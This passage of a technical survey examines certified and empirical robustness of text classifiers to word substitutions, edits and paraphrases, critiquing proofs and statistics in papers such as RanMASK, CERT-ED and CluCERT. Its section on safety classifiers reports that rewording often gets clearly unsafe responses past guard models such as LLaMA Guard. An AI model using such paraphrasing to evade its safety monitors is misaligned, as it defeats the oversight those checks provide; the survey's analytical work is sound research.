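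Another group of methods bounds derivatives. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a growth bound matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper bound on how steeply output $i$ can change with input coordinate $j$ anywhere in the input domain. They derive it for CNNs, LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word and carry a memory forward) and S4, a newer sequential design. During training they add the sum of the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards smaller slopes.

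*S-GBT*, which appeared in June 2026, adds limits $T_{ijk}$ on the second derivatives and covers LSTMs and CNNs. If swaps change the input vectors by $\delta$, its inequality is

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\ \le\ \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

The inequality is true, but the second term can only weaken it, because $M$ already limits the slope everywhere and the first term is a valid bound on its own. A second-derivative bound helps when we combine it with the actual gradient at $x$, as in the curvature certificates described earlier. In the earlier example $f(x)=1-x-2x^2$, with inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the steepest slope has size 3 and the second derivative has size 4. Moving from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score by 1. The first term alone bounds this drop by 1.5, both terms together bound it by 2, and the actual gradient at 0 plus the curvature term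 gives exactly 1.

Penalising curvature could still make a network more robust in practice. *S-GBT* reports gains in "certified robust accuracy" of up to 23.4%, but it calculates them from accuracies under attack. The largest gain comes from a CNN that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Its accuracy under an attack called PSO was 90.7%, compared with 67.3% for the growth bound matrix alone.

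This comparison is doubtful even as a result about attacks. The network's accuracy without an attack was only 63.3%, and it could score 90.7% under attack because the test used only inputs it had already classified correctly. The 67.3% matches the figure from Bouri and Saoud, who describe their sample as random test inputs. If that sample included misclassified inputs, the two percentages have different denominators. As a share of all inputs, the new network's result is about $0.633\times0.907=57\%$, which is below 67.3%. The same conversion reverses all 12 comparisons between the two methods.

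Neither paper reports how many inputs its inequality certifies. For the LSTM, *S-GBT* computes the bounds only for the last step in each reading direction, so a proof for the whole network would also need bounds for the earlier steps and the readout.

### Are the listed words synonyms?

The synonym list determines which texts the certificate covers. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's list, although a real attacker may use any word. If the attacker uses an unlisted word, the certificate is still true, but it doesn't apply to the altered text.

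The direction of the synonym list also matters, because a deployed system sees only the altered text. Ye and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric, but lists of the eight nearest neighbours need not be symmetric. A rare word may have a common word among its eight nearest neighbours without being among the common word's eight.

Synonym lists can also contain words that don't fit the context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". The dictionary database WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" matches the sense here. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps made by an attack that draws on WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the original word's sense, and 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense.

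Lists built from embeddings did even worse on this test. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. Around 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

These figures probably overstate the problem for certificates. Jia and colleagues use at most eight neighbours, with a distance limit and a language-model filter, and closer neighbours are more likely to be suitable. WordNet is also a strict standard, since a word can be a harmless substitute in a film review without being a dictionary synonym. For instance, Jia and colleagues allow "best" to become "better", which changes the meaning but usually not whether the review is positive.

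Unsuitable words in a synonym list make a certificate harder to obtain, as "fine" did in the example, and may lead a network to ignore differences that matter, but they do not make the certificate false. Missing words are more dangerous, because the proof then does not cover some harmless rewordings.

### Reordered and rewritten sentences

Even a perfect synonym list produces only texts with the same structure as the original. "The acting is great, though the plot drags" expresses much the same opinion as the example review, but one-for-one swaps can't produce it. A bag-of-words classifier gives the same score to any reordering of the same words, so its certificate covers reorderings too. It doesn't cover the rewritten sentence, because "though" and "drags" could have any score. For a network that takes word order into account, the certificate doesn't cover even reorderings.

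Zhao and colleagues tested CISS against two attacks that combined synonym swaps with other changes. One paraphrased each text by altering its grammatical structure, and the other added, deleted and replaced words. On IMDB, CISS scored 74.4% and 74.3% against the two attacks, about two points below its certified accuracy for swaps alone. On Yelp, it scored 80.7% and 83.1%, compared with a certified accuracy of 90.58% for swaps alone. These results suggest that some robustness carries over to rewritten text, but they cover only the rewrites that the two attacks produced, so a different paraphrase of the same review could still change the classifier's answer.

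## What can be guaranteed against any small number of edits?

The threat model can cover words that are on no synonym list by allowing any word and limiting only the number of changes. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, so it also works for texts of different lengths. Adding "really" to the front of "I like this film" is one edit, but it shifts every later word, so the two texts differ at every position.

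### Hiding most of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, a form of randomised smoothing for word replacements. It makes copies of a text with $h$ words. In each copy, it keeps $k$ words at random positions and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. The network is trained on texts masked the same way.

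Suppose the adversary replaces $d$ words. If a copy hides all of them, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text, so the network must give the same answer. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the kept positions, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them miss every changed word. The adversary can therefore affect only a share

$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

of the copies, and no class's vote share can move by more than $\Delta$. If the leading class has a share $p$ of the votes, the answer cannot change as long as $p-\Delta>\tfrac12$.

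Take a 20-word sentence and keep four words in each copy.

| Changed words | Copies that hide all of them | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | Above 0.70 |
| 2 | 63.2% | Above 0.868 |
| 3 | 49.1% | Above 1.009, which is impossible |

If each copy kept only two words, three changes could be certified when the vote share exceeds 0.784, but the network would have to classify the sentence from those two words. The replacements can be anything, including misspellings and invented words, because the argument uses only the copies in which they are hidden.

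Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by observing that a class can only lose votes it had. If $\beta$ is the share of the affected copies that voted for the leading class before the change, that class loses at most $\beta\Delta$. This bound is correct, but $\beta$ depends on which words the adversary picks. Zeng and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for randomly chosen words, found that the average was very close to $p$, and used $p$ in its place. In the 20-word example, this substitution lowers the required vote share from 0.70 to 0.625 for one change and from 0.868 to 0.792 for two, but three changes still cannot be certified.

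This substitution can produce a false certificate because an adversary does not pick words at random. Suppose the network outputs "positive" on every copy that keeps the word "love" and on 55% of the copies that hide it. One copy in five keeps "love", so the vote share is $0.2+0.8\times0.55=0.64$. The tightened rule gives $0.64-0.64\times0.2=0.512$, which is above one half, so it certifies one change. But if the adversary replaces "love" with a word that makes the network output "negative" whenever it is visible, the share falls to 0.44 and the prediction flips. The simple bound is also 0.44, so it issues no certificate.

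With the tightened rule, RanMASK certified more than half of the texts in AG News, which contains short news items sorted by topic, against the replacement of any five words. On SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, it certified more than half against the replacement of any two. Each certificate has a nominal 5% chance of error, compared with the 0.1% common for images. The gap in the proof probably inflates these results somewhat. With 90% of the words hidden, certifying a 38-word text, about the AG News average, against five changes requires a vote share of 0.90 under the tightened rule and 0.95 under the simple one.

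Hiding so many words lowers accuracy slightly on news topics but much more on sentiment. Accuracy on AG News was 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, certifying two words lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%, and masking 90% of the words left the classifier no better than guessing. Several words in a news item usually indicate its topic, whereas the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word that most copies hide. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to models that rank documents.

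### Deleting words instead of masking them

A masked copy has the same length as the original text, so the argument fails if the adversary inserts or removes a word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes each word independently with probability $q$, leaving no gaps, and the network classifies the remaining words.

Deletion alone is enough to cover all three kinds of edit. If the adversary inserts a word, a copy that deletes it could equally have come from the original text. If the adversary replaces $r$ words, a copy loses all $r$ of them with probability $q^r$, and the remaining words then have the same distribution for both texts. Any vote share can therefore move by at most $1-q^r$. The lead of the top class, with share $p_A$, over the runner-up, with share $p_B$, can shrink by twice that amount. Huang and colleagues prove that no mix of $r$ edits gives a worse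 bound than $r$ replacements, so the certified radius is

$$r=\Big\lfloor \log_q\Big(1-\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}\Big)\Big\rfloor .$$

With a deletion rate of 90% and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm is 4.85, so the certificate covers any four edits. For the 20-word sentence, a deletion rate of 80% leaves four words on average. With two classes, certifying one, two or three edits then requires a top vote share of at least 0.70, 0.86 or 0.988, respectively. These thresholds are close to those for masking, but this certificate also covers insertions and deletions.

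Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%, however long the text is. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results on five datasets, again with a 5% chance of error. Each row uses the same deletion rate for both methods and gives the median radius.

| Task | Average words | Rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with deletion | Edits certified by deletion | Replacements certified by masking |
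|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 7 |

Deletion has a larger advantage than equal radii suggest, because far more texts lie within two edits of a review than within two replacements. On satirical news, at the same certified accuracy, the deletion certificates covered up to $10^{10}$ times as many texts. But the radii are small relative to the length of the texts, with two edits amounting to less than 1% of an average IMDB review. Raising the deletion rate to 99% increases the median radius on these reviews to six, but leaves about two words per copy and reduces accuracy to 68%.

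Clare, an attack that can insert and merge words as well as replace them, left the deletion method with 67.9% accuracy on AG News and the masking method RanMASK with 77.3%, both at a 90% rate. The two defences did not face equally strong attacks, because Clare had ten minutes per text and RanMASK runs more slowly. Clare made 8,891 queries on average against the deletion method and 4,253 against RanMASK.

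Long texts can tolerate more deletion than short ones, and a single rate for all of them wastes this. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate grow with the length $n$ of the text:

$$q(n)=\max\big(q_{\min},\ 1-k/n\big).$$

The method keeps about $k$ words of any text above a certain length. With $q_{\min}=0.9$ and $k=23$, for example, it deletes 90% of a 230-word text and 95% of a 460-word text.

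A variable rate complicates the proof because an adversary who inserts words also changes the deletion rate. This makes short copies more likely and long ones less likely, even when the copies themselves are the same. Huang and colleagues therefore look for the worst network consistent with the observed votes. They give each possible copy a weight (its probability under the original text) and a value (its probability under the altered text), then find a lower bound on the total value that the winning class must keep. Because the rate depends only on length, they can check each combination of numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements instead of every altered text.

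Compared with fixed-rate masking and deletion, the adaptive methods raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They also enlarged the median certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only four or five extra edits. In a text of a few hundred words, each extra edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by about ten million.

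### Moving words around

In edit distance, moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, handle reordering directly. They represent a text as a list of word vectors together with a permutation that gives each vector its position. Synonym swaps change the vectors, reordering changes the permutation, and insertions and deletions change both. Each operation has its own random noise and its own radius. For reordering, the noise shuffles words within random groups of size $\lambda$, and the certificate holds if the total distance that all words move is at most

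$$\lambda\,(p_A-p_B).$$

For a 20-word text with one group of 20 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 16. Swapping two neighbours moves each by one place, so the certificate covers eight separate swaps of this kind. It also covers moving one word eight places, because the eight words it passes each shift by one. Moving the first word to the end costs 38, which is over the limit. (A full shuffle makes this bound needlessly strict, since shuffling a reordered text gives the same distribution as shuffling the original.)

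The same accounting makes the insertion and deletion certificates much weaker than they sound. Text-CRS models a deleted word as a blank that moves to the end of the text. If the adversary deletes the first of $n$ words, the total distance is $2(n-1)$, but even a unanimous vote certifies a distance of only $n$. In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues conclude that, for texts longer than two words, the published bounds cannot guarantee stability against even one arbitrary deletion or insertion. The certificates can still cover some changes, such as deleting a word near the end, which shifts few words. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks, but leave out attacks that paraphrase whole sentences.

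### Counting characters

All the methods so far rely on random copies. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives a deterministic certificate that needs only one run of the network. Its method, LipsLev, counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Interval bound propagation can't handle insertions or deletions, because it needs inputs of fixed length. Even for replacements alone, the adversary may put any character at any position, so a box around the allowed texts would contain every text of that length.

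LipsLev extends the Lipschitz constant to edit distance. If one edit can change the gap between the current class $c$ and a rival $j$ by at most $G_j$, then $m$ edits can change it by at most $mG_j$. The certified radius is therefore the smallest value of

$$\Big\lfloor\frac{s_c(x)-s_j(x)}{G_j}\Big\rfloor$$

over all rivals. This is the margin formula for a linear classifier with edits in place of a norm. A gap of 2.6 and a constant of 1 certify two edits.

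Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute $G_j$ for a convolutional network using the ERP distance, because they need a distance that also works between layers, where characters have become vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the ERP distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. The first factor in $G_j$ is the largest change that one character edit can make to the sequence of character vectors. Each convolutional layer contributes a factor for the most it can amplify a change. This factor sums the norms of the weights at each position in the window, because a character appears in several overlapping windows. The last factor is the norm of the difference between the two classes' readout weights.

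Like other products of layer bounds, this one is usually far too large for an ordinary network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1. On AG News, the resulting classifier had a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. Verification was at least four orders of magnitude faster than with earlier methods.

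A radius of two characters covers different edits from a radius of two words. Changing "good" to "great" takes four character edits but only one word edit, so LipsLev's certificates mainly cover typing errors.

| Method | What it counts | Changes covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | Words | Replacements | Probabilistic, with a gap in the tightened bound |
| CERT-ED | Words, in its experiments | Insertions, deletions and replacements | Probabilistic |
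| AdaptDel | Tokens, which may be words or pieces of words | Insertions, deletions and replacements | Probabilistic |
| Text-CRS | Distances that words move and changes to their vectors | Synonym swaps, reordering, and some insertions and deletions | Probabilistic |
| LipsLev | Characters | Insertions, deletions and replacements | Deterministic |

A certificate against word edits also gives one against character edits. One character edit amounts to at most two word edits, as when a new space splits "together" into "to gether", so a radius of two word edits covers any single character edit. CERT-ED's median radius on AG News is two, so it protects about half the texts from every one-character change, while LipsLev protects 38.80%. But CERT-ED needs thousands of runs of the network per text and has a 5% chance of error.

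### Certificates for a shortened text

Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) can apply it to ChatGPT-3.5, a large language model accessed only over the internet.

 

CluCERT first uses a language model to rank the input's words by importance and keeps only a fixed number of them. In Wang and colleagues' example, a 15-word sentence about an airline becomes "The response delayed flights was thoughtful and showed genuine concern passengers." CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies in which synonyms replace some of the remaining words. It groups the copies by their embeddings, keeps only the largest group, and takes a majority vote. A formula like RanMASK's converts the vote into a radius. The average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On the same shortened inputs, RanMASK's averages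 were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

These radii count changes to the shortened text, but an adversary edits the full text. A single edit there could alter the importance ranking and change which words are kept. Suppose "response" drops out of the airline example and "for" returns before "passengers". Every word in between moves up one place, so the new shortened text differs from the old one at 9 of its 11 positions. A radius of three or four words would not cover that. Certifying the original sentence would require a proof that $d$ edits to it cause at most $d$ replacements after shortening, which Wang and colleagues do not give.

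The proof has a gap even for the shortened text. It assumes that hiding a changed word makes the two copies identical, as in RanMASK, but CluCERT fills each hidden position with a synonym of the word that was there. If the adversary has changed "good" to "bad", one copy might contain "fine" and the other "awful". The formula also replaces a worst-case factor with the vote share, as RanMASK does, and ignores the grouping step. If 55% of the copies form one group and 45% another, a change that moves 10% of them can make the second group the largest and replace every vote that counts.

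CluCERT may still be a useful defence. On AG News, the TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT and 47.1% against RanMASK. But CluCERT's radii are better read as estimates of stability than as certificates for the text a user typed.

### When one edit changes the meaning

A small edit can change the correct answer, such as adding "not" to the earlier review "the movie was good". A classifier that gets both versions right has a certified radius of zero at each, whatever the proof technique. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, such as sentiment analysis, where the answer may depend on a single adjective. Spam and unreliable news can usually be recognized from many words, which fits the larger radii for those tasks.

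Certifying larger edit distances does not solve the problem of paraphrases. Turning the earlier review "great acting, slow plot" into "the acting is great, though the plot drags" takes six word edits, ignoring punctuation, and the original has only four words. A certificate for four edits would cover every text of four words or fewer, because the adversary could replace or delete every word. A classifier with such a certificate would have to give the same answer to "terrible acting, dreadful plot". At any text length, if a paraphrase replaces most of the words, an edit ball large enough to contain it also contains texts with the opposite meaning.

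In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues consider edit distance a better threat model for text than a norm ball, but acknowledge that it is "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

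## How often does rewording a text change a classifier's answer?

None of the certificates for text covers free paraphrasing, so the evidence about it comes from experiments. Researchers reword a set of texts, run the classifier on every version and report the flip rate, which is the share of texts for which at least one tested rewording changes the answer. Published flip rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the classifier, how many rewordings the researchers tried, how they chose them, and whether the rewordings kept the original meaning.

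### Financial sentences

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) attacked two models that label financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The models were FinBERT, a small classifier built on BERT, and FinGPT, a large language model adapted to finance. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to reword the sentences.

tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reviews the version that appeared in a finance journal in 2026. For each sentence, GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases. The attack favoured those that GPT-4o places close to the original but the target model places far from it. It tried at most three per sentence, and only if GPT-4o confirmed that the sentiment was unchanged.

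On the Financial Phrase Bank, a standard collection of sentences from financial news, FinBERT's answer changed for 30% of the attacked sentences and FinGPT's for 22%. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0%, even though it had trained on this collection. On two collections it had not trained on, FinBERT's answer changed for 54% and 50% of the attacked sentences, and FinGPT's rates were in the low forties.

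In one of the review's examples, a model can label "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" positive but label "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" neutral. Many of the flips involve single words that usually signal good or bad news. FinBERT correctly labels a sentence saying that a loss "narrowed", but switches to negative if the sentence says the loss "fell".

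The two models also fail differently. FinGPT's answers mostly changed from positive to neutral, and on every collection fewer than 11% of its positive answers became negative. FinBERT's answers changed to the opposite class more often. As tommijohnsen points out, a trading system that follows the label would lose its signal when the label becomes neutral, but would trade in the wrong direction when the label becomes its opposite.

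The flip rate rises with the number of rewordings tried. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured this for FinBERT on 185 sentences from the same collection, counting only paraphrases within a semantic budget. With 4 randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, about 11% of the sentences had a flip. With 25 it was about 31%, and with all the available paraphrases about 39%. If every paraphrase of every sentence had the same independent chance of causing a flip, a rate of 11% for 4 would imply about 52% for 25. The measured rate is much lower, which suggests that the flips are concentrated in a minority of the sentences. But the rate was still rising when the paraphrases ran out, so it could exceed 39% if more were tried.

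*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate, 93.4%, for a more aggressive attack on financial language models such as FinBERT.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrased responses. Qwen 1.5 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, wrote the original responses and the paraphrases, and judged which paraphrases to keep.

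Each classifier gives a response a safety score between 0 and 1 and labels it unsafe if the score is below 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bins: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), confidently safe (0.75 or more) and ambiguous (in between). The table gives the flip rate in each bin.

| Safety classifier | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
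| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% |

The rates in the first column suggest that rewording often gets a clearly unsafe response past the classifier, but their precision is unknown because Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many responses each bin holds. A rate of 60.00% could be 3 responses out of 5, and 35.71% could be 5 out of 14, though larger bins could also give these percentages. With 3 out of 5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The last column is more reliable, at least for Granite Guardian 8B, because a rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 responses.

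The asymmetry between the columns is less surprising if most of the responses were harmless. A low score would then often be a false alarm caused by particular wording, and a paraphrase without that wording would correct it. The flip rates count every change of label, whether the original label was right or wrong.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a much lower rate. An adaptive rewording attack got past fine-tuned safety classifiers in only 3.3% of cases. This is a lower bound, because the attack had a reduced budget and Leong didn't test several other kinds of attack. The two results are compatible because Leong counted only successful evasions, whereas Pinneri and Louizos counted flips in both directions, on different classifiers and texts.

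### Larger models

Many developers now ask a general-purpose model for a label instead of using a specialised classifier. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Each model had to decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supports a written claim. Another model reworded the claims in seven ways, such as correcting the grammar, making the tone more cautious, or inserting one typical chatbot word.

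For each kind of rewording, usually fewer than 15% of answers changed, and most models' accuracy did not change significantly. Wu and colleagues ran every model ten times per claim and used the share of "support" answers as the model's confidence. A cautious tone raised that share in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.09 on average for claims that the evidence refutes. Inserting a single cautious word such as "approximately" raised it by 0.01 to 0.04. These shifts rarely changed the verdict because most shares were close to 0 or 1, so the margins were large compared with the shifts.

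The same pattern appears in medicine, where *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about medical images. Rephrasing the questions flipped 74% of its predictions on one dataset, although its accuracy was 78.7%. Targeted fine-tuning cut the flips to 114 of 861 predictions, or 13%. The model's uncertainty on a single run predicted well which answers would flip. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of cases lowered the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%.

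Two other studies give similar rates for single rewordings. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 to identify which step of a recorded task had gone wrong. After another model reworded one passage of the input, GPT-4.1 named the same step in 241 of 285 records in one condition and 248 in the other, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 239 in both. About 15% of the answers therefore changed, but neither model's accuracy changed detectably because the changes roughly cancelled out. In GPT-4.1's first condition, 12 right answers became wrong and 16 wrong answers became right.

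*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label job tasks as exposed to automation or not, and reworded the instruction while keeping the task descriptions the same. Across three versions of the instruction, 84.3% to 88.7% of the labels matched the originals. An outside adversary normally can't edit the instruction, but whoever writes it can unintentionally change hundreds of labels, and a certificate for changes to the input text would not cover this.

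These rates look much better than FinBERT's, but they are not directly comparable because most of them come from testing one rewording at a time, without searching for one that changes the classifier's answer.

### Did the reworded texts mean the same?

A flip is a mistake only if the right answer stayed the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* showed that the older synonym-swapping attacks often changed the right answer too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues that reached the same conclusion, and they therefore limited their own attacks to single-character changes.

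Language models are better at rewording, but they still sometimes change the meaning. Four researchers on Wu and colleagues' team compared 282 rewritten claims with the originals and judged 81.8% of them consistent in meaning. The figure was 90.0% for rewrites that added one decorative word and 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers. The judges agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although a measure that is less affected when most answers are the same gave 0.71. Since even specialists disagree, no formal definition of a paraphrase will match everyone's judgement.

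Checking a sample of all rewordings also doesn't show whether the flips came from changes in meaning. If 18% of the rewrites changed the meaning and fewer than 15% of the answers flipped, the rewrites that changed the meaning could in principle account for every flip. Checking the flips themselves is more informative. The medical study did this and found that only ten of its 114 flips came from rewrites that altered the clinical question or reversed its meaning. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, human reviewers rated 56 of 60 rewrites as equivalent and the other four as slightly different, so changes in meaning probably explain few of the flips there.

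The problem is worse for attacks that search, because a search for paraphrases that flip the classifier's answer also finds ones that change the meaning. If 2% of a model's paraphrases change the meaning and each sentence has 25 paraphrases, about 40% of the sentences will have at least one faulty paraphrase, for which a different answer may be correct. The financial attack used GPT-4o both to write and to check the paraphrases, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps.

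The study of safety classifiers has the same weakness, and its judge is a much smaller model, with 4B parameters. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. A stricter confidence threshold raised this to 92%, but the judge then missed more than 90% of the equivalent pairs. The error rate may be lower on the study's own paraphrases, since a model meant to preserve meaning will produce a higher share of equivalent pairs than a general test set contains.

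Some of the published examples are doubtful. One classifier scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so the two differ in meaning and could reasonably get different labels.

Faulty paraphrases can't explain all the flips, however. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked a set of polite refusals by hand, then scored them with LLaMA Guard 8B as replies to many prompts. Every refusal had an average score of at least 0.959 across prompts. Yet 14 of the 19 alternative wordings had a score that differed from the original refusal's by 0.79 or more on at least one prompt. The original's average was 0.999, so these differences were almost certainly falls from safe to unsafe. The classifier is usually stable on refusals, but a few combinations of prompt and wording produce severe errors.

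### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. If the paraphrases have scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and $\hat p$ is a common target, the training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|.$$

The target comes from the classifier's own scores, so no person has to label the responses. Using the mean score as the target reduced flips the most, but it pushed scores upwards until some classifiers labelled no response confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate test fell. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a classifier works, because one that calls every response safe never flips.

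Their preferred target depends on the shape of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the majority, which scored as less safe. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. Otherwise it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious. With this rule, accuracy rose for five of the six classifiers and hardly changed for the sixth.

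The average flip rate of LLaMA Guard 8B fell from 44.53% to 24.66%. The first of these figures is the plain mean of the three bins, so a bin with a handful of responses counts as much as one with over a thousand. (The corresponding mean after training is 27.8%, so the second figure must come from some other calculation.)

This average can also fall while the number of flips stays the same. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident, moves all scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so no label changes. It still lowered ShieldGemma 9B's average from 29.82% to 1.07%, only by moving responses between bins.

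Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem, and it gives a less flattering picture of the training.

| Safety classifier | First labelled unsafe: before | After | First labelled safe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.09% | 50.00% | 0.54% | 1.59% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.49% | 36.78% | 1.29% | 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.66% | 65.35% | 1.48% | 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.44% | 46.84% | 4.28% | 3.63% |
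| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38% | 35.71% | 1.09% | 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64% | 33.80% | 0.84% | 3.56% |

Flips became rarer among responses first labelled unsafe, but for five of the six classifiers they became more common among responses first labelled safe. Whether the total number of flips fell depends on how many responses of each kind there are. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the total rose if fewer than about one response in ten was labelled unsafe and training did not change that share.

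Even a large, real fall in flips would not certify robustness, because the training formula includes only the paraphrases that someone generated and places no limit on the score of any other. By contrast, the interval bounds used in certified training cover every combination of listed synonyms. The formula also averages the error across paraphrases, so the result can be small even when one paraphrase flips the label. If 19 paraphrases score 0.9, one scores 0.4 and the target is 0.9, the average error is only 0.025, but the label flips for the paraphrase that scores 0.4.

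Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten as legal prose, melodrama, Shakespearean English and pirate talk, none of which appeared in the training data. After training, the classifiers still changed their answers on 56% to 82% of the ambiguous responses. For confidently safe responses, the flip rate fell for three classifiers and rose for the other three, including LLaMA Guard 8B, which went from 6.47% to 10.04%.

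A classifier can also be consistent without being accurate. ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate fell from 34.99% to 6.54%, the largest relative drop, but its accuracy afterwards was only 49.12% on a test with two possible answers.

### Six edits in a seven-word sentence

Pinneri and Louizos open with an example in which a safety classifier gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, so it labelled the second unsafe. The sentences don't mean exactly the same thing, because only the second describes the conversation as unsafe. But both are harmless if the classifier's task is to judge the response itself.

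Turning the first sentence into the second takes six word edits. Five of the original's seven words are replaced and one is deleted, leaving only the opening "I". The two sentences about operating profit are closer, at four edits in thirteen words, but that is still twice the typical certified radius for short news items.

A certificate for six edits needs a 90% deletion rate. At that rate, 48% of the copies of a seven-word sentence would contain no words, so the classifier would have to classify the sentence mostly from empty copies and single words.

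As with the film reviews, an edit radius that large would also include texts that should get a different answer. "I would be happy to answer that" is four edits from the original refusal, and a good safety classifier should treat the two differently if the question was about something dangerous.

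## Can a region of embedding space stand for every way of saying one thing?

Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning, so some researchers define the threat model in embedding space instead of over words. They collect many wordings of a sentence, draw a shape around their embeddings, and try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. A successful proof covers every text whose embedding falls in the shape, however many words have changed. The method's weakness is the embedding gap, the mismatch between the shape and the sentences it should represent.

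### Drawing a box around rewordings

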